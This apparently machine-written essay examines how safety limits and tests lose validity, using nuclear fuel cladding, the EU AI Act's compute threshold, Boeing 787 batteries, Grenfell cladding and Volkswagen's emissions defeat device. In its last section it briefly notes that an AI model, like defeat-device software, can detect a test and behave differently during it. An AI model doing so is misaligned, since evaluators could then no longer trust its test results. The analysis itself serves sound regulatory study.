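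The main evidence came from tests by Hobson, who oxidised Zircaloy-4 alloy tubes in steam, dropped them into water, cut them into short rings and squashed the rings at temperatures from 23 to 150 °C. The regulator's staff took 135 °C as the temperature of the tubes once water had refilled the core. At that temperature, the rings lost all their ductility (their ability to deform without breaking) when the brittle layers made up about 44% of the original wall. The staff then replaced this figure with one that was easier to specify, 17% oxidation, calculated from time and temperature with a standard equation. The new limit was slightly stricter than the old one. The ring results held only for tubes oxidised below 1204 °C, so the temperature limit was needed as well.

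The regulators could have set a more lenient limit based on another set of tests, in which tubes that were free to move survived sudden cooling with a large margin. The commissioners found these results reassuring but declined to rely on them, because nobody could calculate all the forces on a tube in a real accident. They reasoned that a tube with some ductility left would have the best chance of surviving unforeseen forces.

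Later experiments supported this decision. In the early 1980s, Uetsuka and colleagues clamped tubes so that they could not shrink freely as they cooled. Hache and Chung conclude that the 17% limit was adequate even for these tubes, though the margin was much smaller than for loose ones. In another experiment, a fuel rod broke up at only about 16% oxidation, but it had reached about 1330 °C, well above the temperature limit.

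All of this evidence came from new or nearly new tubing. Operators have since started leaving fuel in the reactor for longer because it is economical, which raises the fuel's burnup, the energy produced per tonne. In tests abroad in the early 1990s, high-burnup fuel performed worse in simulated accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then paid Argonne National Laboratory to reassess the limits, and published the results in 2008 as *Cladding Embrittlement During Postulated Loss-of-Coolant Accidents*.

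The Argonne researchers took short sections of new tubes and of fuel rods that had been in commercial reactors. They oxidised the sections in steam at up to about 1200 °C, cooled them to 800 °C, and then either let them continue cooling slowly or quenched them in water. They then squashed rings at 135 °C, much as Hobson had done, to find the level of oxidation at which the metal became brittle.

| Tubing | Hydrogen in the metal (parts per million) | Brittle above: slow cooling | Brittle above: quenched at 800 °C |
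|---|---|---|---|
| New tubes, modern manufacture | trace | 17–20% | 17–20% |
| High-burnup Zircaloy-4 | about 550 | 8% | about 5% |
| High-burnup ZIRLO | about 540 | 9% | 5% |
| High-burnup M5 | about 110 | 18% | 14% |

The old limit of 17% oxidation was about right for new tubes, including new tubes of alloys that did not exist in 1973. Used Zircaloy-4 and ZIRLO tubes could become brittle at less than a third of that limit. The comparison is approximate, because Argonne calculated oxidation with a newer equation than the one behind the limit. The 5% figure for quenched Zircaloy-4 is also inferred from similar materials, because Argonne quenched only one used sample of that alloy. That sample had more hydrogen than the others and was already brittle at just under 8% oxidation.

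Hydrogen explains most of the difference. During years of normal operation, the cooling water slowly corrodes the tube, and some of the hydrogen released soaks into the metal. In an accident, this hydrogen lets the part of the wall that still carries the load absorb more oxygen, and absorb it faster. Alloy composition had no significant effect of its own on new tubes. M5 performs better after long use because it has absorbed much less hydrogen.

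The NRC report also shows how a rule can define its range by the wrong variable. The regulation applied to only two of the older alloys, so suppliers of newer ones needed case-by-case reviews and frequent exemptions, although the choice of alloy turned out to matter little. It set no corresponding boundary for hydrogen or burnup, and the familiar alloys moved outside the calibrated range for both while in the reactor.

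The Russian alloy E110 has nearly the same nominal composition as M5, but it failed much sooner when heated in steam at around 1000 °C. M5 lasted about 6,000 seconds before its oxide layer broke down and let in hydrogen, while E110 lasted only 500 to 700 seconds. The researchers attribute much of E110's sensitivity to manufacturing, especially surface finish. A calibration range that lists only chemical composition would not distinguish the two alloys.

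The effect of the cooling method also depended on whether the tubes were new or used. In new tubes, it made no difference whether the researchers quenched the metal at 800 °C or let it cool slowly, so anyone testing only new tubes could reasonably have dropped quenching from the protocol. In used tubes, however, quenching lowered the threshold by three or four percentage points.

### A second substitute and an inherited heating rate

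Used fuel tubes are radioactive, so researchers can handle them only behind heavy shielding. For many of its tests, Argonne instead used new Zircaloy-4 charged with hydrogen, adding a second substitute to the first. This let the researchers vary the amount of hydrogen, which they could not do with tubes from a power station.

When the metal cooled slowly, charged and used tubes became brittle at similar levels of oxidation. The researchers could not make the same comparison for quenched metal, where the thresholds are lowest, and said many more tests would be needed to judge charged tubes as a substitute for used ones.

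In most of the charged samples, the hydrogen was spread evenly around the tube, to within 30 parts per million. In used tubes it can vary by 100 parts per million either way, and it does not have time to even out during a short accident. When the researchers tested two charged samples with uneven hydrogen, both were brittle at about 5% oxidation, although their average hydrogen content suggested they would be ductile. Tests on evenly charged tubing may therefore make used tubes look safer than they are.

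Researchers can also carry an old condition into new tests without checking that it still makes sense. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution Toward Fuel Fragmentation* (Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues, 2026) traces the main accident experiments on high-burnup fuel back to furnace tests at Argonne. Later programmes in several laboratories kept the same heating rate of 5 °C per second, which came from early embrittlement studies. The review finds that this rate does not represent the temperature history of an actual accident, and that the results may not apply to every accident regulators consider.

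That concern is growing because the industry wants to raise burnup to about 75 gigawatt-days per tonne, above the 63 to 70 of the rods that supplied Argonne's high-burnup samples. At higher burnup, fuel pellets may also crumble, and the fragments can move inside the tube or escape from it. The embrittlement limits do not address this type of failure. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the 1973 rule also contains a general requirement that the core remain in a shape that water can cool. The regulators included it partly as a safeguard against failures they had not foreseen. When a rule states its purpose as well as its numerical limits, an assessor can still check whether that purpose is met after the limits no longer fit.

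The NRC has been slow to act on its own evidence. It began work on a replacement rule, 10 CFR 50.46c, in 2003 and proposed it in March 2014 as *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, citing newly identified ways in which tubes become brittle. In March 2016, the staff asked the commissioners to approve the NRC's *Draft Final Rule* (2016). According to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), the commissioners had still not adopted it as of 2 February 2026, and publication was estimated for November 2027.

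The NRC has merged a planned rule on more highly enriched fuel into a wider reform of reactor licensing. In July 2026, Power Magazine reported that the agency's chairman expected the commissioners to review a final licensing rule around the end of the year or early in 2027.

The Argonne results mean that meeting the 17% limit is poor evidence that a used tube containing a lot of hydrogen is ductile. They do not establish that any particular reactor is unsafe, because an accident would first have to oxidise its older tubes beyond the new thresholds.

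### Training computation in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers).

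Training computation is an indirect proxy for harm because it measures what a developer put into a model rather than what the model can do. It is a reasonable guide for models built with similar methods, since those trained with more computation are usually more capable. But developers keep improving their methods and data, so they need less computation each year to reach the same capability. Estimates of the rate vary. The table shows what happens to a model that would have needed exactly 10²⁵ operations at the start, if the requirement falls by a factor of three or six each year.

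| Time since calibration | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

After three years, a developer could build an equally capable model with 1/27 of the computation at the slower rate (3 × 3 × 3) or 1/216 at the faster rate (6 × 6 × 6). If the original model was dangerous enough to justify the extra duties, the new one is too, but the presumption no longer covers it.

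Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose, which can't be determined from the efficiency figures. A regulator worried about a fixed danger, such as help with making a weapon, should lower it every year. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the leading models improve, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations may fall well behind them, so a regulator who wants to supervise only the leading developers should raise the threshold.

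More computation at the time of use can also improve a model's results, even though its training computation stays the same. A developer can let a finished model work on a problem for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

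The Act counts some computation beyond the main training run, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data before release. It does not count the computation later used to answer users. If efficiency improved equally for every developer, a regulator could correct the resulting bias by moving the threshold. But computation at the time of use can change how models rank, which no threshold on training computation alone can correct. A smaller model that uses a lot of computation on each answer may outperform a larger one that answers at once.

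There is still a good case for using training computation as a first filter. Developers can estimate it easily before training begins, without having to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model. The filter also exempts most small developers from detailed assessment. Some false alarms are acceptable because their immediate result is closer scrutiny rather than a ban. Missed models are a more serious problem, so the filter needs a second criterion that can catch them.

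Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk after considering other criteria, including its performance on benchmarks and its number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that, exceptionally, it does not present systemic risk.

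The Commission can also change the number without a new Act. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. This procedure could be much faster than the NRC's, but it starts only if the Commission decides a change is necessary.

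The Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for an amendment. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability. More efficient hardware makes each operation cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross the threshold, but it does not make a model trained with 10²⁵ operations more capable.

### Recording the range and deciding when to recalibrate

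Whoever sets a limit should record its calibration range next to the number. The record should describe products by the properties that affect the harm, which may differ from those used to identify them in a catalogue. For fuel tubes, the record should include hydrogen content and surface finish as well as the alloy's name. The table gives shortened examples.

| Entry | Ship steel | Fuel tubes | AI training computation |
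|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Sudden fracture from a small flaw | A core that water cannot cool | Large-scale harm from a highly capable model |
| Covered by the original data | Plate from wartime ships | New Zircaloy tubing, oxidised below 1204 °C | Models built with the methods of about 2023 |
| Not covered | Stronger steels | Tubes with much absorbed hydrogen | More efficient training; heavy computation at the time of use |
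| Quantity to monitor | Yield strength and type of steel | Hydrogen content | Operations needed for a fixed capability |

The record should also list the conditions that testers never varied, such as the heating rate in the fuel experiments. Such a condition may have a large effect that the test data cannot show. The list should include equipment details that seem trivial, too. Researchers at Argonne saw the oxide layer on one batch of Zircaloy-4 break down after 5,000 seconds in a test chamber 686 mm long. When they repeated the test in a 610 mm chamber, they saw no breakdown after 5,400 seconds.

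The range a limit was calibrated on can have gaps. The used tubes that Argonne tested had hydrogen contents of about 110 or about 550 parts per million, with nothing in between. The researchers drew a straight line through the results as a guide, but warned that they needed more data to know the true shape. A record that gave only the minimum and maximum would make the limit look better supported for a tube with 300 parts per million than it is.

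Several kinds of event should trigger a review:

- A new product has a property outside the recorded range. The manufacturer can check this at the design stage, before anyone depends on the product.
- A slow change reaches a size agreed in advance. Suppose a regulator will accept a training threshold that is out of date by a factor of ten. If efficiency triples each year, the regulator has about 25 months before the next review, and if it rises sixfold, about 15.
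- Suppliers repeatedly need exemptions. The NRC's frequent exemptions for new alloys were a sign that the products had outgrown the rule.
- A spot check disagrees with the limit. Testers can regularly take a few of the newest or most heavily used products and measure them with a more realistic test, as the Naval Research Laboratory did with full-thickness steel.
- Someone changes the test equipment, the substitute material or the equation that turns readings into a result.

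The review should first settle whether moving the limit would be enough or whether, as with the air flasks, the regulator needs another test.

Collecting new data can take years, so the record should also include an interim limit. A regulator could use the strictest threshold found in the nearest comparable material, which for a quenched fuel tube with a lot of hydrogen would be 5% rather than 17%. This may be too cautious, but it gives suppliers a reason to pay for the missing tests. The record should name who is responsible for the decision and give a deadline for making it.

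## Reproducing the conditions of use: aircraft batteries and building facades

A test can produce accurate measurements and still mislead if it leaves out part of the system in which the product will be used. Investigators have documented this for Boeing 787 batteries and for the cladding of Grenfell Tower in London.

### One nail in one cell

The 787 carries two lithium-ion batteries of the same model. One is the main battery, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity when the main engines are off. Each battery has eight cells in an aluminium case, and a ground wire connects the case to the aircraft's electrical return network so that static charge cannot build up. Boeing contracted the power system to the French company Thales, which subcontracted the batteries to GS Yuasa in Japan.

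The main danger is thermal runaway, in which a cell's own reactions heat it faster and faster until it swells and vents hot gas through a safety valve. An internal short circuit can start this. An airliner can probably cope with one venting cell, so the danger depends largely on whether the heat spreads to the battery's other seven cells.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) describes a test that GS Yuasa ran in November 2006. Its engineers drove a steel nail into one cell of a fully charged pre-production battery to cause a short circuit. The cell vented smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. The battery had no ground wire and was not connected to a charger.

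Boeing concluded from this test and the good record of a similar cell that a shorted cell would only release smoke, which the ventilation system could remove. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's proposed certification plan, which did not include an internal short-circuit test.

Boeing also had to estimate how often a cell would vent. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design in service and knew of no failures among them. When nothing has failed in T hours, the standard upper estimate of the failure rate is −ln(1 − C)/T, where C is the confidence level. GS Yuasa chose 60% and adjusted the result for the size of the cells. In its safety assessment, Boeing estimated that venting with smoke would occur less than once in ten million flight hours.

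### Three events in a year

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. A mechanic opened the equipment bay and saw two flames at the auxiliary battery, where thermal runaway had spread from one cell to the others. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed as the aircraft climbed over Japan. The crew landed at Takamatsu and evacuated the aircraft by slide, and four of the 137 people on board suffered minor injuries. Six of the eight cells had vented. Regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing had modified the batteries. On 14 January 2014, one cell vented in a modified battery on a 787 parked at Narita, but the runaway did not spread to the other cells.

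The official reports give the fleet's flight hours, rounded up, at the second and third events.

| Period | Events | Fleet hours | Observed rate | Multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to Takamatsu | 2 | 52,000 | 1 in 26,000 hours | about 385 |
| Up to Narita | 3 | 250,000 | 1 in 83,000 hours | about 120 |

Two or three events are enough to reject the estimate, though too few to establish the true rate. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more events in 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 74,000. Each aircraft has two batteries, so if Boeing meant the figure to apply to a single battery, the multiples halve, but the gap is still very large.

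The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) says GS Yuasa should have used a confidence level of 90% or 95% instead of 60%. By the formula above, 95% would have multiplied the estimate by only 3.3. Treating industrial cells as a substitute for aircraft cells was probably the larger error. The two kinds of cell had somewhat different chemistry, and the American investigators found no documented comparison of how they would be used or in what environment.

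Boeing's estimate of how often a cell would vent was wrong for reasons unrelated to the ground wire, which can affect what happens after a cell has already shorted. Boeing was also wrong about the wire's effect.

### The missing ground wire

In November 2013, the Japanese investigators repeated the nail test three times at a space centre in Kakuda. They pierced cell 6, where the Takamatsu failure had very likely begun. In two of the tests, they connected a ground wire, a charger and an electrical load, as on the aircraft. In the third, they left the battery ungrounded and unconnected, as GS Yuasa had done.

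With everything connected and the battery at 30 °C, all eight cells vented within 46 minutes. The current in the ground wire peaked at 1,630 amperes, and the wire then melted through. At 70 °C, the top of the battery's operating range, at least four cells vented before the investigators stopped the test after eight minutes. At 30 °C with nothing connected, only the pierced cell vented.

The damage suggested how one cell's failure spreads to the others. A shorted cell swells, melts the insulation around it and touches a steel bar that braces the case. If the case is grounded, this completes a circuit. A large current arcs between the cell and the bar, as in arc welding, and the extra heat sets off the neighbouring cells. Without the grounding wire, the swollen cell still touches the bar, but very little current can flow. The battery from Takamatsu had the same kind of weld between cell 6 and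 the bar.

The Japan Transport Safety Board concluded that the 2006 test very likely showed no spread because the wire was missing. But the results of two more nail tests, which American investigators ran in March 2014, are harder to reconcile with this explanation.

| Test | Starting temperature | Ground wire | Runaway spread to other cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | typical of the equipment bay, about 10–15 °C | no | no |
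| US, 2014 | 11–14 °C | yes | no |
| Japan, 2013 | 30 °C | no | no |
| Japan, 2013 | 30 °C | yes | yes |
| US, 2014 | 70 °C | no | yes |
| Japan, 2013 | 70 °C | yes | yes |

In the American test with a ground wire, there was arcing and the wire melted, but no other cell vented. In the hot test without a wire, every cell vented and there was no arcing. The wire was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for runaway to spread.

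All six results would fit if a cool battery can absorb the heat of one failed cell, a hot battery cannot, and a battery at a temperature in between can do so only without the extra heat from arcing. This is only a guess from single runs, some of which might have gone differently if repeated. In the Japanese tests at 30 °C, the battery without a ground wire also had no charger or load, so two things changed at once.

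The real failure in Boston does not quite fit the pattern, because runaway spread there at an ordinary equipment-bay temperature. The American test at that temperature was designed to restore the missing ground connection, but it included only a ground wire and lacked the aircraft's other paths to ground, through the shielding of the signal cables and the battery's mounting rails.

### The test nobody required

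Adding only a ground wire to GS Yuasa's 2006 test might well not have changed the result, because runaway did not spread in the American test of 2014, which had a ground wire and ran at about the same temperature. The more serious mistake was to treat a single development test as proof that runaway would not spread.

The FAA's special conditions for the 787's batteries required a design that ruled out self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) reports testimony from Boeing and the FAA that, at the time, both believed only overcharging could cause such an increase. The certification programme therefore concentrated on overcharging. GS Yuasa subjected batteries to overcharging, excessive discharge and external short circuits at 70 °C, but none of these tests caused thermal runaway in a cell, so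 they could not show whether runaway would spread.

There were reasons to doubt that belief. By about 2000, researchers working on car batteries for the US Department of Energy had found that an internal short could cause thermal runaway, which might spread to other cells. In November 2006, the same month as the nail test, a 787 development battery caught fire at the company that made the charger. Investigators suspected that one cell had shorted internally and that at least one other had then overcharged.

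The nail test had other weaknesses. The battery tested was not the final design, and its cell vents were arranged differently. GS Yuasa did not heat it to its maximum operating temperature. Boeing and its suppliers said they had done other nail tests on whole batteries, but they had no records to show the investigators. Boeing nevertheless assumed in its safety assessment that runaway would stay in one cell, so it never analysed what would happen if it spread.

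The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA require a test in which one cell goes into thermal runaway in a battery installed as it is on the aircraft, under the conditions that produce the worst outcome. It also warned that the way testers start the runaway affects the result. In tests on single 787 cells, investigators compared a nail, an indentation that leaves the cell's case intact, and a small heating pad. The highest temperature at the same point on the case ranged from about 240 to 375 °C, and the heating pad produced the hottest cells. A rule that required only shorting one cell would let the manufacturer choose the mildest method.

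### Good parts in a bad assembly

Engineers often test components because they are cheaper than whole systems and make it easier to find the cause of a failure. But a safety feature that works in a component may not work in the assembly. In the 787 investigation, engineers simulated repeated starts of the auxiliary power unit, which draw the heaviest current from the battery. They tested the cells individually, then reassembled them and tested the complete battery.

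In the complete battery, an aluminium rivet on one cell reached 157 °C. The plastic film that keeps a cell's electrodes apart melts at about 130 °C, and the engineers later found that it had melted near the rivet. They found no such melting after the tests on individual cells. The battery's own sensors did not accurately track the cells' temperature because they were on metal bars that were cooler than the cells and warmed up later.

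Wear may be part of the explanation, along with assembly. The cell had already been through several simulated starts, and the joint at the rivet seems to have deteriorated with use. Both possibilities are reasons not to approve a battery based on one test of new, separate cells.

### The panels on Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats whose owners had recently added cladding. A fire that began in a kitchen in June 2017 spread up and around the outside of the building, and 72 people died. The cladding panels consisted of 3 mm of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two 0.5 mm sheets of aluminium. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast.

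English guidance allowed a panel on the outside of a tall building if its surface met "Class 0", a British rating that a product could obtain through two small-scale tests. One measures how far flame travels along a flat strip of material placed beside a source of radiant heat. The other measures how much heat a sample 225 mm square gives off in a small furnace. Both can be accurate, but they are of little use for predicting how a wall will burn. When a small, flat sample of aluminium-faced plastic panel is heated from the front, the aluminium shields the plastic, whereas a facade fire can also reach the panels from behind and at their edges.

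The guidance also accepted class B on the European scale. The main test for that class puts a gas burner in the corner between two pieces of cladding 1.5 m high, large enough for testers to fix the panels as a builder would. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), builders could either rivet flat panels of this product to a frame or have a fabricator score and fold them into shallow trays, called cassettes, that hang on hidden rails.

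The manufacturer, Arconic, had both versions tested in 2004. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* reports that the riveted panels achieved class B, while the cassettes burned so violently that the laboratory could not classify them. Arconic called this a "rogue result" but did no further tests to check. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry records that the panels on the tower were cassettes.

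The two versions used the same plastic and aluminium and differed only in shape and fixing, so a rating for "the panel" had no clear meaning. Yet a British certification body issued a certificate implying that the product met the relevant standards in both forms. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* reports the Inquiry's finding that Arconic had not told the certifier about the cassette test. After more tests in 2013, Arconic decided to certify both versions only as class E, which means a product can resist a small flame for a few seconds. According to The Independent, it did not tell its British customers. Arconic responded that a subsidiary had supplied the panels, and it denied that the subsidiary had sold an unsafe product.

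### What a whole wall adds

The British large-scale test, BS 8414, uses a wall more than 8 m high with a shorter wall at right angles to it. Builders put up the complete system, including the panels, insulation, the gap between them and the fire barriers in the gap. A stack of burning timber in a chamber at the bottom imitates a fire coming out of a window. Under the usual criteria, the system fails if the temperature 5 m above the chamber rises by more than 600 °C for at least 30 seconds within the first 15 minutes.

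After the Grenfell fire, the government commissioned seven of these tests on combinations of aluminium panels and insulation.

| Core of the panel | Stone wool insulation | Plastic foam insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene | fail | fail |
| Polyethylene with fire retardant | pass | fail, with both foams tested |
| Material of very limited combustibility | pass | pass |

The middle row is the best argument for testing whole systems. The same panel passed with one kind of insulation and failed with another, so no test of the panel alone could have correctly predicted the results for both walls.

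The large-scale test also omits some conditions found on real buildings. Apart from the fire chamber, the test wall has no windows or ventilation openings. It has not been aged by weather, and its builders know that inspectors will examine their work. At Grenfell, the fire probably entered the cladding through the plastic surround of a kitchen window, which the standard wall does not have.

England has since reduced its reliance on such tests. In 2018, the government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 m tall, with some exceptions. In 2022, it banned metal panels with a polyethylene core on new buildings of any height. In March 2025, it removed Class 0 and the related British ratings from its guidance. The large-scale test remains an option for some buildings outside the 2018 ban.

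The ban still depends on small laboratory tests to establish that a material hardly burns. This is easier than predicting how a combustible panel will behave in a particular wall, which requires knowledge of the whole wall. A panel that contains almost no fuel cannot contribute much to a fire, however the builder attaches it.

### Choosing what to keep

An engineer could object that no test includes everything, and that the missing feature looks obvious in hindsight. A 787 battery has a charger, cables, brackets and neighbouring equipment, and it goes through cold nights and pressure changes. Reproducing all of this for every test would be very expensive and could introduce new errors. In the hot Japanese test, the flames came from sparks between the nail and the test frame, neither of which exists on an aircraft.

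The objection is right that a realistic test can miss relevant conditions. Boeing and its contractors ran more than 40 kinds of test after the 2013 events, and the Japanese investigators still could not establish what had caused the short circuit at Takamatsu. All three events happened in January to aircraft based in Tokyo, so cold may have contributed, but nobody has proved it. A realistic test planned in 2006 could easily have left out cold nights.

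The objection does not excuse every omission, though. A test can leave out the colour of the battery case because colour has no effect on how heat or current moves, but a ground wire and a folded panel matter because the wire gives current a new path and the fold changes how the panel is exposed to flames. Testers can first describe how the failure would develop, then list the installed features that could add energy, open a new path for it or remove a barrier. Someone who installs or maintains the product can help by checking the list, since designers may not think of a bracket or a window surround as part of their system. Any opponent missing from the test also belongs on the list, such as active defenders in AI cyber tests that lack them.

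The next step is to find out which features matter, preferably by starting with the complete installation and removing one feature at a time. With five features, this takes six tests, while testing every combination takes 32. If removing a feature does not change the result, later tests can probably omit it. The Japanese investigators removed the ground wire, the charger and the load together, so their tests cannot fully separate the three effects.

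Tests that change one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of features. The wire seems to have made a difference at 30 °C but not at 70 °C. Similarly, sudden cooling weakened used nuclear fuel tubes but not new ones. Testers should therefore try together the pairs of features they most suspect of interacting, and test the complete system under its worst permitted conditions at least once. They should also repeat the important tests, because if runaway spreads in half of all cases, a single test has an even chance of missing it. Even after five tests without spread, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

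Some doubt will remain, and the design can allow for it. The draft FAA guidance that Boeing used for the 787 called for a more cautious analysis or design where engineers couldn't fully justify a critical assumption. Boeing did this after the fleet was grounded by improving the insulation between the cells, putting the battery in a steel enclosure and adding a duct to carry gas out of the aircraft. When a cell vented at Narita in 2014, the enclosure contained the electrolyte and the gas went overboard, although nobody had found out why the cells were failing.

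## When the tested product, its maker or its user adapts to the test

Adding missing conditions to a test is of limited help if the test changes how people or products behave. A battery cell reacts the same way to being pierced by a nail whether or not a sale depends on the result, but a carmaker, a smoker or an AI model may adapt to the test.

A maker can optimise for the test, so that the test result improves more than the product does. A user can behave differently from the machine that stands in for users in the test. A software-controlled product or an AI model can detect the test and behave differently during it. All three can produce the same gap between laboratory results and real operation, but they need different remedies. Cars provide unusually well-documented examples of each, because instruments can measure exhaust and fuel use on the road.

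### Diesel cars that recognised the test

American regulators approve a car after running it on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. They limit pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the work. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two dirtiest cars as Volkswagens.

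| Car | NOx in the laboratory, as a multiple of the US limit | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the US limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | about 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | about 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| Third car, with urea injection | no laboratory result | 1 or less, except about 10 on the mountain road |

The first Volkswagen therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The road tests were easier in one respect, because the engines were already warm and a cold start usually raises NOx. None of the cars had indicated a fault. The second Volkswagen also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km. It averaged six times the limit on that trip but met the limit while cruising steadily on flat stretches.

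These measurements showed a gap but not its cause. Driving uphill can raise any diesel's emissions, as the third car showed, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three vehicles. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) September 2015 notice of violation, the company admitted the real cause only when it became clear that regulators would not approve its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation.

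The cause was software that switched the emission controls fully on only during a test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the notice. These signals can reveal a test because, on rollers, the wheels turn while nobody steers and the speed follows a published pattern. US law calls such software a "defeat device" and prohibits it.

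To expose the fraud, the regulators needed a test that the software could not distinguish from ordinary driving. The laboratory readings were correct, so repeating the laboratory test or using more accurate instruments would not have helped.

### Europe's road test

Since September 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass a Real Driving Emissions test, in which portable instruments measure a car's emissions during 90 to 120 minutes of driving in city, country and motorway traffic. The route is not fixed, so a manufacturer cannot tune the engine to a single pattern of speeds.

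The laboratory limit for a diesel car is 80 mg of NOx per kilometre, and the road test allows a multiple of it. At first the multiple was 2.1, or 168 mg, to give manufacturers time to redesign their cars. In January 2020 it fell to 1.43 for new models, and the excess was meant to cover only the error of the portable instruments. In September 2023 it fell to 1.1, or 88 mg. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the early allowances as an unlawful relaxation of the limit. They won in 2018, but the EU's highest court overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue.

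The road test also covers only a limited range of conditions, including temperature and altitude. A manufacturer can still optimise for that range, but doing so is much closer to making a clean car than optimising for one laboratory cycle is.

### The legal gap in fuel use

Cars also burn more fuel and emit more carbon dioxide (CO₂) on the road than in official tests, and most of this gap is not due to fraud. The old European laboratory test used gentle driving, and manufacturers could lawfully test with a fully charged battery in a laboratory as warm as 30 °C. By 2017 the gap had grown to about 40%, according to the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024). The EU then introduced a more realistic laboratory test, the WLTP.

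The ICCT (2024) calculated from German drivers' fuel records that the new test cut the gap between official and on-road emissions in 2018 from 33% to 8%. By 2022 the gap had grown to 14.1%. Official emissions had fallen by 7.3% over those four years, and on-road emissions by only 2.3%.

Regulators could correct a constant gap with a multiplier. A growing gap suggests that manufacturers are finding improvements that count in the laboratory but do less on the road. Changes in drivers' habits could also explain the growth. In either case, a correction calculated in 2018 would have been too small by 2022.

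Since 2021, new cars in the EU have also had to carry a meter that records the fuel they use. In the first year of data, the Commission found that petrol cars used 23.7% more fuel on the road than in the official test, and diesels 18.1% more. That sample covered only 7% of the year's new cars, came mostly from a few manufacturers and contained too many heavy vehicles. In a later analysis of about 8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023, the ICCT put the gap for combustion cars at 18% to 19%. The latest official dataset, which the European Environment Agency compiled from 2024 readings, covers just over 9 million cars.

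### Drivers who do not plug in

Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap, mainly because of their drivers. These cars can run on a battery charged from the mains or on an engine. To calculate an official CO₂ figure, regulators assume what share of the distance people will drive on electricity. This share, called the utility factor, rises with the car's electric range.

| Year of registration | Official CO₂ (g/km) | CO₂ on the road (g/km) | Ratio |
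|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 139 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 28 | 138 | 4.9 |
| 2024 | 24 | 145 | 6.0 |

The 2021 figures are the Commission's. The others come from *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, in which the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) analysed official meter readings. The 2024 figure is based on 220,000 cars. From 2021 to 2024, the hybrids' official value fell by about 40%, while their emissions on the road rose slightly. Conventional cars registered in 2024 emitted 169 g/km, only a little more than the hybrids.

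T&E also reports that regulators assumed drivers would cover 84% of the distance on electricity, but the meters showed 27%. That error is large enough to explain most of the gap. If a hybrid's official value is 28 g/km and assumes the engine runs for 16% of the distance, the car must emit about 175 g/km with the engine running. Running the engine for 73% of the distance would raise the average to about 128 g/km, close to the 138 g/km measured on the road for cars registered in 2023.

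electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) gives average emissions 99 g/km above the official values and about 840,000 new plug-in hybrids a year. If each car travels 240,000 km, one year's new cars will eventually emit about 20 million tonnes more CO₂ than those values imply.

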